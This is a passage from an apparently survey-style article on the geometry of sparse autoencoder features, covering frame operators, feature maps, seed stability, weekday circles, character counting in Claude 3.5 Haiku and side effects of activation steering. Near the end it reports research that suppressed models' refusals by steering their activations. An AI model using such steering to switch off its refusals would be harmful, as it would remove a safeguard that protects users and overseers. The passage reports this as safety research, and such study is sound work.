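F̂ = E[ĥĥᵀ] = Σᵢ E[zᵢ²] vᵢvᵢᵀ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[zᵢzⱼ] vᵢvⱼᵀ

The second-moment matrix of the reconstructions is F̂ = VCVᵀ, where C is the matrix of averages E[zᵢzⱼ]. Replacing C with the identity gives the dictionary's ordinary frame operator, F = VVᵀ. For a unit vector q, qᵀFq measures how crowded that direction is, and qᵀF̂q measures how much energy the reconstructions have along it.

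The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the trace of vᵢvⱼᵀ is ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩. With directions of length 1, therefore,

trace F̂ = Σᵢ E[zᵢ²] + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iᵢⱼ = E‖ĥ‖²

The trace is thus the sum of all the individual terms and effective interferences, which is the energy that Costa and Tolooshams divide up. It is also the sum of the eigenvalues of F̂. The same codes and directions give both the weighted pairs and a global spectrum.

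Take the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) again, with each feature active at strength 1 on a tenth of inputs. F has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4 however the features are used. F̂ depends on how often they occur together:

| Use | I₁₂ | Eigenvalues of F̂ | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0.16 and 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Always together | 0.06 | 0.32 and 0 | 0.32 |

When the features always occur together, the reconstructions lie on a single line, as the zero eigenvalue shows. Reversing the second feature's direction while keeping the strengths the same lowers the trace of F̂ to 0.08 but leaves F unchanged, so F̂ also retains some of the sign information that F loses.

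Weighting F can also recover correlations. In Prieto and colleagues' network without a ReLU, F was the identity matrix, so it did not show how the words were arranged. Weighting F by the covariance of the words gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are the variances of the leading principal components.

Usage weighting also removes a weakness of the ordinary frame operator F, which grows when an SAE replaces one direction with ten parallel ones. F̂ depends only on the reconstructions, so it stays the same however a dictionary splits them among features. For the same reason, it contains very little information about the features. If the SAE reconstructs well, F̂ is close to the second-moment matrix of the activations, which researchers can compute without an SAE. To connect the spectrum of F̂ to features, they would have to project each decoder direction onto the eigenvectors of F̂, as the spectral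 measure does for F.

For the Pythia SAEs, F̂ has about 295,000 distinct entries, each averaged over all tokens, while the table of effective interferences has 134 million pairs. The larger table is still necessary for some questions because the trace contains only the net cross-terms. A net contribution of 20 per cent can come from positive terms of 21 per cent and negative terms of 1 per cent, or from 35 and 15 per cent.

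## Observations: maps of whole feature dictionaries

A full table of feature pairs is too large to read, so researchers summarize a dictionary as a picture, a few clusters or a list of eigenvalues. These maps often look orderly, but it is hard to tell whether the order comes from the language model, the text it processed or the SAE.

### Making a map

The first step is to choose a measure of similarity, usually the cosine between two decoder directions or a count of how often two features are active together. These can give different results, as they did for the nine Llama features that Bhalla and colleagues tried to group. A co-activation count also depends on its window, because two features may often be active in the same document but never on the same token.

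The similarities then go into a graph that links each feature to the features most like it. A clustering method can divide this graph into groups, and a projection method can draw it in two dimensions. Another approach treats the decoder directions as a cloud of points and computes its covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues describe the shape of the cloud. This matrix is the dictionary's frame operator divided by the number of features, computed after subtracting the average direction from each decoder direction.

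UMAP, the usual projection method, finds each point's nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane by pulling neighbours together and pushing other points apart. The picture keeps much of the information about which features are neighbours, but it doesn't reliably show the distances between clusters or their size and density, because UMAP rescales distances separately around each point. Some distortion is unavoidable, since 2,305 points can all be equally far apart in a space of 2,304 dimensions, but only three can be on a plane. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost equally far apart, so any flat picture of them must make some pairs look closer than others. A clump in such a picture therefore needs to be checked in the original space.

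Clustering and UMAP both start from similarities between pairs of features. The result is global because each feature's position depends on all the others, but it cannot contain a relation that is missing from the pairwise similarities, such as the exclusive-or of three features.

### Parallelograms and word length

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) mapped SAE features from Gemma 2 2B at three scales, named after atoms, brains and galaxies. At the smallest scale, the researchers looked for parallelograms like the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form in word embeddings. They also looked for trapezoids, in which the steps within the two pairs are parallel but differ in length. They computed the difference between every pair of feature vectors and clustered the differences, expecting each cluster to represent one relation, such as the step from a country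 to its capital.

This search found mostly noise in SAE decoder directions. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's first-layer activations for pairs of words with known relations. The largest component of the differences between paired words' activations mainly tracked word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" and "Bern", which distorts the trapezoid that the four names would otherwise form. The researchers made the clusters much tighter by removing such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in which known groups differ most relative to the spread within each group.

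The method is given the groups and finds directions that separate them, so some tightening was guaranteed. The improvement was also in activations, so it is evidence that irrelevant directions can hide a relation, but not that the dictionary's features form parallelograms.

### Lobes of features that fire together

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that tend to occur in the same text also point in similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 and ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, through the model. Two features counted as co-occurring if both were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They converted these counts into similarities and grouped the features into what they call lobes, without using the decoder directions.

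When the features were divided into two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three lobes, the prose separated into dialogue and short messages in one lobe and scientific papers in another. Of the five measures of co-occurrence tested, the phi coefficient (the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables) gave the lobes that best matched the geometry.

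The null hypothesis was that lobes are unrelated to position. In one test, the researchers clustered the same features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and measured how well the clusters agreed with the lobes. Agreement was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled labels. In the other, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. Its accuracy on held-out features was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

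These figures rule out chance but don't measure the strength of the relation, because with this many features even modest agreement is many standard deviations above chance. For example, if 16,384 features were split into two equal lobes in each grouping, a score 954 standard deviations above chance would require only about 64 per cent of the features to fall in matching lobes, compared with 50 per cent for shuffled labels. The link between co-occurrence and cosine similarity was weaker in the first layer than in layer 12.

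The existence of a code lobe is weak evidence about the network on its own, because the Pile contains both source code and prose, and features that detect programming symbols will occur together in any model that has them. It is more interesting that the lobes partly match the feature directions. This does not necessarily conflict with Costa and Tolooshams's argument that training pushes co-active features apart, since their argument concerns features active on the same token, while Li and colleagues counted features active anywhere within 256 tokens.

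### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, the null hypothesis was that the decoder directions are a sample from an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. The covariance eigenvalues of such a sample still vary. For 16,384 points in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that they range from about 0.4 to 1.9 times their average, and that the hundredth largest is only about a tenth smaller than the largest.

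Li and colleagues found a much steeper decline, which roughly followed a power law. They fitted the 100 largest eigenvalues at each layer and found slopes of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. On the fitted curves, the hundredth eigenvalue is about a ninth of the first at layer 12 and about a third of the first at layers 0 and 24. The researchers suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions, but did not test this.

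They also report that the features cluster most strongly in the middle layers. Their measure should be highest where clustering is strongest, but they describe it as reduced there, so it is unclear what they found.

The eigenvalues of the model's own activations fell much more slowly than those of the dictionary. The dictionary's steep decline therefore does not simply reproduce the activations' spectrum, and some of it may come from how the SAE distributes its features. Li and colleagues do not establish the origin of the power law.

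### Groups that run through the layers

A map is more useful if its groups predict what happens when someone changes the model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, using small maps built for individual prompts. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for facts about ten countries, translations of English words and different forms of verbs.

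For each prompt, they took the five strongest SAE features at every token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and discarded features that were active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text. The remaining connected groups often corresponded to a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city".

A correlation over one short prompt is a crude measure. Two features active only on the token "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, so a link may mean only that both respond to the same word. The map does not use decoder directions.

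To test the groups, Deng and colleagues set the features in one group to zero and strengthened those in another. When they swapped the China group for the Nigeria group, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". They worded the test prompts differently from the prompts used to find the groups. The average success rates were:

| What they swapped | Country facts | Translation | Verb forms |
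|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Swapping only the single most influential feature for each country or relation worked less well, with success rates of 83, 83 and 75 per cent on the country facts. Deng and colleagues conclude that concepts are distributed over many features. But a group usually spans several layers and a single feature only one, so part of the groups' advantage may come from intervening in more places.

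Most of the groups were fairly specific to one task. Removing groups for country facts left accuracy at 93 per cent on translation and 100 per cent on verbs. Removing the verb groups lowered accuracy on other tasks more, to 73 per cent on country facts and 64 per cent on translation.

The method finds candidate groups automatically, but the researchers chose the final ones by hand, partly by looking at the effect of removing them. Automatic descriptions of the features were little help. For example, none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. The tests show that the chosen groups affect the output in these tasks, mostly in one model, but not whether the positions of the features matter.

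### Hierarchies that come from the encoder

Cosine similarity and co-activation counts treat two features symmetrically, so they cannot show that one concept is a special case of another. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each feature by the set of inputs that activate it. If every input that activates feature A also activates feature B, A lies below B on the map.

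Such a map can show a hierarchy that isn't in the data. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points in a plane, with no hierarchy among the clusters. The features for inner clusters covered 92 to 95 per cent of the neighbouring outer clusters, while the features for outer clusters covered only 70 to 73 per cent of the inner ones. The inner clusters therefore looked like parents of the outer ones. Because a ReLU feature has a straight boundary, one that includes a cluster near the middle tends to include whatever lies beyond it.

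A hierarchy in the data may not appear among an SAE's features. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using about 169,000 tokens labelled by their first letters. These labels form an exact hierarchy, since every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each prefix, they found the most selective feature that was active on at least 70 per cent of its tokens. The feature for the longer prefix lay strictly inside the feature for the shorter one in only 0.8 per cent of 58,104 nested pairs. In 39 per cent, both prefixes had the same feature.

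Some of the hierarchies in these SAEs make sense. When the upper feature was active on less than 1 per cent of tokens, 70 per cent of the pairs were true cases of a specific term below a general one, such as "Reuters" below news media. But 87 per cent of the lower features had a much broader feature above them. At best, inclusion between activation regions provides candidates for a person to check.

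### What happens when a dictionary grows

Dictionary size affects every map described so far. When a larger SAE splits one feature into several with similar directions, a map based on cosine similarity gains a cluster of points, and the frame operator gains weight along their shared direction. The density of points in a map therefore depends on how many features the SAE has for each subject.

The tiling of common manifolds that Michaud and colleagues describe could increase the largest eigenvalues in the Gemma power law, and so could the blended features that Peng and colleagues expect in small dictionaries. Repeating a map with dictionaries of several sizes would be a simple way to find which parts of it depend on size.

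Adding features to a dictionary does not always separate concepts more cleanly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the inputs on which a group of ReLU features are all active form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If dogs lie in the middle of the region for pets, no such region can contain all the other pets but exclude the dogs, however large the dictionary is.

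### How much of a dictionary returns with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting point for training. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

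For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of features were shared across seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still had clear interpretations, so a single run misses some features worth knowing about.

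Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs that penalise the sum of the activation strengths shared more features than TopK SAEs did. The team that made the public SAEs for Gemma 2 told Paulo and Belrose that all of them started from the same seed, so apparent agreement between their layers may partly reflect the shared starting point.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the same features as another SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million activations reconstructed nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its features had a close match in the reference. With 50 million activations, the share rose to 29 per cent.

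In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as matched in another run if that run had a feature whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features had a match in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent had one in at most 5 per cent. These features were more stable than those Paulo and Belrose studied, but the matching rule was looser because it ignored the encoder, and the model and layer were different.

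The unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their automatic descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower frequency. Most maps, however, give every feature one point, so about one point in ten on a map of this dictionary would almost certainly disappear if the dictionary were trained with a different seed.

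More training reduces the problem without removing it. The unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

### Random networks as a control

Sensible labels can make a map seem correct. To test whether such labels are good evidence, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Few of these features reappeared across seeds, yet many received automatic descriptions that scored well. They cite an earlier study by Heap and colleagues, which also found plausible interpretations for SAEs trained on random transformers.

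This is possible because even a transformer with random weights gives different tokens different vectors. An SAE can learn a feature that detects the token "def", and a description such as "the start of a Python function" will predict when that feature is active, even though the model has learned nothing about Python.

The same control would help interpret the lobes in Gemma. A random network would probably also have a code lobe, since its token detectors would fire together on code. But if the network places its tokens at random, the directions of those detectors should not match the lobe. Li and colleagues compared the real directions with random vectors, which is a weaker control because random vectors lack any geometry that an untrained network and SAE training produce together.

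### Forcing dictionaries to agree

One response to instability is to restrict the decoder directions. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision models by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, allowing only a small deviation. To keep the computation manageable, it replaces the activations with 32,000 cluster centres.

On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine between matched features from different runs was 0.93 for the restricted SAEs, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE, while the explained variance stayed at about 89 per cent. Some of this stability arises because the runs use the same kind of anchor points and, in the published pseudocode, start with every direction placed on one of those points. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't establish that the features are the ones the network uses. Better evidence comes from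 a test on images that each combined four known objects, in which the restricted SAEs identified the objects with about 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 81 per cent for TopK.

The restriction also reduced the dictionary's stable rank, which is the sum of the frame operator's eigenvalues divided by the largest one, from 142 to about 6. The largest eigenvalue therefore rose from less than 1 per cent of the sum to about 17 per cent, even though both dictionaries reconstructed the same activations equally well. This is strong evidence that a dictionary's spectrum can depend more on the SAE than on the network.

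Gerasimov and colleagues tried a different remedy. They pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This method requires training several SAEs first.

### Whether the global structure is more stable

Unstable features would matter less if different dictionaries captured the same shape. Bhalla and colleagues found signs of this in Llama, where SAEs divided a manifold differently but still captured it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related idea on whole dictionaries, that the unstable features from different seeds share a subspace.

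The leading directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features explained nearly as much of the variation among another SAE's unstable features as the second SAE's own leading directions did. The unstable features also occupied a smaller subspace than the stable ones, with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the space, compared with 80 per cent for the stable features.

A random direction would have about 60 per cent of its squared length in a subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions, so much of the overlap between seeds would occur by chance. The fit worsened little from one seed to another, which is more informative than the overlap.

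An artificial example shows how this kind of instability could arise. Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they learned for the crowded plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time. The subspaces these features spanned were still more similar across seeds than chance would predict. The low rate is a little surprising, because two sets of 12 directions spaced evenly around a plane always match well. Each direction in one set is within 15 degrees of a direction in the other, a cosine of at least 0.97, however the sets are rotated. The SAEs must have represented the plane differently, perhaps by giving it very few features or by blending them with features outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable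 feature in a language model has this origin.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) makes a harder comparison, between SAEs trained on different language models. The researchers paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity on the same text was most similar. After they removed poor matches, such as pairs that responded to punctuation, 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs usually remained.

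They then compared the decoder directions of the paired features using two measures. The first allows a linear transformation of each space, so it can ignore differences in angles and lengths. It gave 0.70 between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The second compares the two tables of distances between features. It gave 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairings. The global subspaces agreed much better than the pairwise distances did. Part of the gap may be due to noise, because most distances in a large dictionary are nearly equal and their exact order means little. The result covers only features that already behaved alike in both models.

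A subspace can be stable even when its individual principal components are not. Peng and colleagues found that individual principal components recurred far less often across text collections than SAE directions did. When several eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate their eigenvectors a long way while barely moving the subspace they span. A map that assigns a meaning to each principal axis can therefore be less reproducible than a list of features.

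A direct test of the lobes in Gemma would be to train several SAEs with different seeds, find the lobes in each, and check whether the same text activates matching lobes and whether those lobes occupy matching subspaces. Repeating the test on a network with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the text.

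## Interventions: whether the arrangement affects behaviour

GPT-2 represents the days of the week on a circle but cannot do arithmetic with them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the circle and tested the model on 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The model completed eight correctly, about as many as random guessing would. The circle may just reflect the statistics of the training text, as Karkada and colleagues argue for the months, and later layers may never use it.

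An intervention can test whether the arrangement of features affects a model's behaviour. A researcher changes the activation's position within a chosen subspace, keeps the rest of the activation fixed, and compares the new output with the predicted one. If a plane encodes the day of the week, moving the activation from Monday to Thursday within that plane should change the model's answer to "What day is two days from Monday?" from Wednesday to Saturday. An equally large change in a random direction should have much less effect.

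Passing this test shows that the plane affects behaviour, but not that the circular arrangement does. A model with the seven days at distinct points in any order would also pass, as long as its later layers had learned to use those positions. Testing the arrangement requires moving the activation to points between days, such as between Monday and Tuesday, and checking predictions about the model's output.

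### Finding the weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE features. In the simplest version of their method, they linked pairs of decoder directions whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. The method works if the SAE tiles a circle finely enough for neighbouring features to have high cosine similarity. The nine Llama features that Bhalla and colleagues tried to group may have been too few for this.

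For each cluster, the researchers switched off all the other SAE features and plotted the reconstructed activations. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The weekdays and months also formed ordered circles in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured overall strength, so the full shape is more like a cone.

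Two unrelated features can also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for features that are truly multidimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into separate cases, one of which takes up fewer dimensions. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent parts. A set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, splits into separate cases because a dog has only one breed.

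Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers used two scores:

- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line.

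An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two indices. With a different combination, the months cluster fell to 105th. The scores can narrow a search, but someone still has to look at the plots.

A perfect weekday heptagon would not strictly meet the definition, although a continuous ring would. If each day were a single point, a line through two of them would contain only those two days, or two sevenths of the distribution, so the feature would split into separate cases.

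### Changing the day

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which can do calendar arithmetic. Mistral solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama solved 29 and 143. Neither model could solve the same problems when they were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

The researchers reduced the activations at the day or month token to their first five principal components and trained a linear probe to map them to the right positions on a circle. They then moved the activation to the position of a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. This is a stricter test than leaving the rest unchanged, because the rest might also encode the original day. The number of days to add comes from a different token, which they did not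 change.

In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. So a circle in two dimensions was nearly enough to determine which day the rest of the network started from. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

Intervening on the circle usually also worked better than swapping all five principal components. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the original day.

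The plane from the SAE cluster also worked. The researchers measured success by how far the new answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) exceeded the old answer's. At layer 8 of Mistral, this difference was 2.01 with the SAE plane and 2.58 with a probe trained directly on the activations. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the difference was still 2.32 with the SAE plane, but the probe trained on activations had almost no effect.

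Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle. The model's top answer depended on the angle, which is evidence about how the days are arranged in the plane as well as about the plane itself. But only seven answers are possible, so a plot of the top answer at each position would show seven wedges even if the ring were continuous.

### A ring or seven points

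Engels and colleagues saw signs that the circle is continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the seven days and moved activations along it. The output changed smoothly, which further supports continuity.

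Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the space between the days more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a ring through the average activation for each day and moved around it at constant speed. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The change was smoother at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened. Layer 28 is so close to the output that changes in the activation turn almost directly into changes in word probabilities, which makes smoothness there weak evidence about how earlier layers represent the day.

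They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affected layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the points for the seven days, and these low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that activations the model normally produces tend to lie in such regions, although Gupta and colleagues caution that the reasons are not well understood. The weekday names caused part of the pattern, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words from the output.

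If the gaps mean something, some text should put activations there. Gupta and colleagues tried several possibilities:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a "late–early" direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
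- **Uncertainty.** Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke, not around the ring towards the other day.
- **Ordinary web text.** Activations for the same day were widely scattered, but mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

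A smooth curve through the days of the week therefore includes points that the model probably does not use, so a global description can add structure as well as lose it. There are only seven days, so the result may differ for concepts such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work.

The arithmetic result still holds, because it needs only the seven positions. But it concerns how the model represents the starting day, not how the model adds. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle to compute. According to that study's title, Llama solves such problems with ordinary base-10 addition. Both findings could be true if later layers read the day from the circle and then add in some other form.

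Curvature matters more clearly when the underlying quantity is continuous. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards number distributions with means between 300 and 700. Moving the activation in a straight line produced predictions far from the intended distributions, while moving it along the curve through the activations produced much closer ones. Bhalla and colleagues took straight steps in Llama, which could not test this difference.

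### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, from Anthropic (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025), gives the most detailed account of a model using a curved shape. It examines how the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up token lengths, infer the line width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. In tests on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it put the breaks in the right places by the third line at every width.

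#### Ten features on a curve

The researchers found ten features that track the number of characters since the last line break. The features came from a crosscoder with 10 million features, which is similar to an SAE but is trained across several layers. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. For most counts, two features were active.

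The researchers also averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of its variance. The ten features reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each decoder direction. This is the tiling that Bhalla and colleagues describe, but with few enough features for a person to examine.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension is not enough to keep 150 counts distinct, while 150 perpendicular dimensions would be wasteful. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions is a compromise between the two. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which could easily have suggested that the model stores it along a single line.

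The ripples are visible in the pairwise cosines, which are positive between directions for nearby counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts even further apart. Someone looking at these cosines without the curve might take them for ordinary interference.

#### Removing and replacing the count

To check whether the model uses the subspace, the researchers removed it from one early layer and, as a comparison, removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the original subspace made prediction much worse only where the next token was a line break. They note that a subspace can usually hold other features in superposition, so removing it may damage more than the intended concept, but they consider this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token.

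They also changed the model's character count directly. In one prompt, the current line had used 42 of its 50 allowed characters, which left too little room for a space and the word "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another. Making this change within the six dimensions, at three neighbouring layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

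The replacement activations were averages that already lay on the curve. The experiment shows that the six-dimensional subspace carries the count, but a differently shaped curve in the same subspace might have worked as well for a model trained to use it. The better evidence that the shape matters comes from how the attention heads use it.

#### How attention heads compare two counts

An attention head moves information between tokens, and inner products between transformed activations determine which tokens it uses. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for line width at a particular offset.

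A simplified version with circles instead of rippled curves shows why this works. Let θ꜀ be the angle for the current count and θ_w the angle for the line width, each proportional to its number. If a head rotates the first circle by an angle δ, the inner product is

cos(θ_w − θ꜀ − δ)

A head's reading is largest when the width exceeds the count by δ, whatever the two numbers are. One head gives the same reading whether the difference is slightly above or slightly below δ, but a second head with a different offset can distinguish the two cases. Claude combines several such heads to estimate how many characters remain.

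The model then places the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If each subspace were a single axis, the cases where the word fits would lie on one side of a straight line, so a linear readout could decide whether it fits. The researchers also constructed "visual illusions", character sequences that divert these heads and disrupt the count.

#### What features and geometry each explain

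The researchers found the mechanism by studying the features. To test whether features were useful, they had first tried probing and patching without them, but made little progress because their probes targeted quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They identified the right quantities, such as the number of characters remaining, from a graph of how features excite and inhibit one another.

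The geometry made the mechanism easier to describe. If ten position features interact with ten width features, a feature-level account may need up to 100 connections, while a geometric account needs a few rotations. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax". But geometric analysis took a lot of the researchers' time, and it is straightforward only when they already know which continuous quantity to look for.

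T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar position features in openly available models, although automatic labels often did not describe the features' role in counting.

### How common such shapes are

The weekday and counting experiments do not measure how much of a network's activation space consists of shapes like these. Engels and colleagues searched a thousand clusters and found few interpretable multidimensional features. They do not know whether other multidimensional features are rare, have too many dimensions to recognise, or exist but were missed by their clustering method. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the counting mechanism is so clear because models are very good at breaking lines. To estimate how common such shapes are, researchers would need to intervene on a random sample of clusters, including those with no recognisable shape.

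### A space defined by its effects

Researchers can also start from effects on the output instead of a shape. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues did this with the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words by measuring the average causal effect of an activation on later outputs across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

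In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Unlike the weekday plane, the J-space is shared by many concepts that have nothing in common except that the model can report them. There is no particular reason to expect a map based on cosine or co-activation to group these concepts.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report that the contents of the J-space carry intermediate steps of silent reasoning and serve as inputs to other computations. These claims are more informative than an effect on what the model writes, because the lens selects representations for that effect. However, they concern which representations belong to the J-space, and do not establish whether the arrangement of those representations affects behaviour.

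### Side effects of steering

Steering a model means changing its behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. If the directions for different concepts overlap, steering one concept may disturb the others. Researchers have also linked interference between features to networks' vulnerability to adversarial inputs.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used five methods to steer refusal, hallucination and bias in three models, and measured the effects on a wider range of behaviour. Performance on social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, fell by up to 76 per cent. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination moved political views by up to 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. The paper does not attribute these effects to any particular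 geometry.

#### Why cosine is a poor guide

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested whether geometry could predict side effects. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, and another model scored the outputs on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect.

The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several modified versions explained 23 per cent. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever direction is used for steering, while the side effects often differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects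 had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

A better predictor uses a steering direction for one behaviour and a probe for the other. Ong and colleagues used ordinary text to estimate a matrix W that maps a change at the steered layer to the resulting change at a later layer, where they trained a probe rⱼ to detect behaviour j. The predicted effect of steering along vᵢ on behaviour j is ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩. The different roles of vᵢ and rⱼ resemble Shi and colleagues' distinction between a feature's storage vector and its readout vector. The predictions' rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine. Among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was correct 68 to 78 per cent of the time.

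A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance in the table of side effects. This pattern emerged from the measured effects, after about 128,000 steered outputs per model. Neither pairwise cosines between the steering directions nor any global analysis of those directions revealed it.

#### Geometry compared with co-activation

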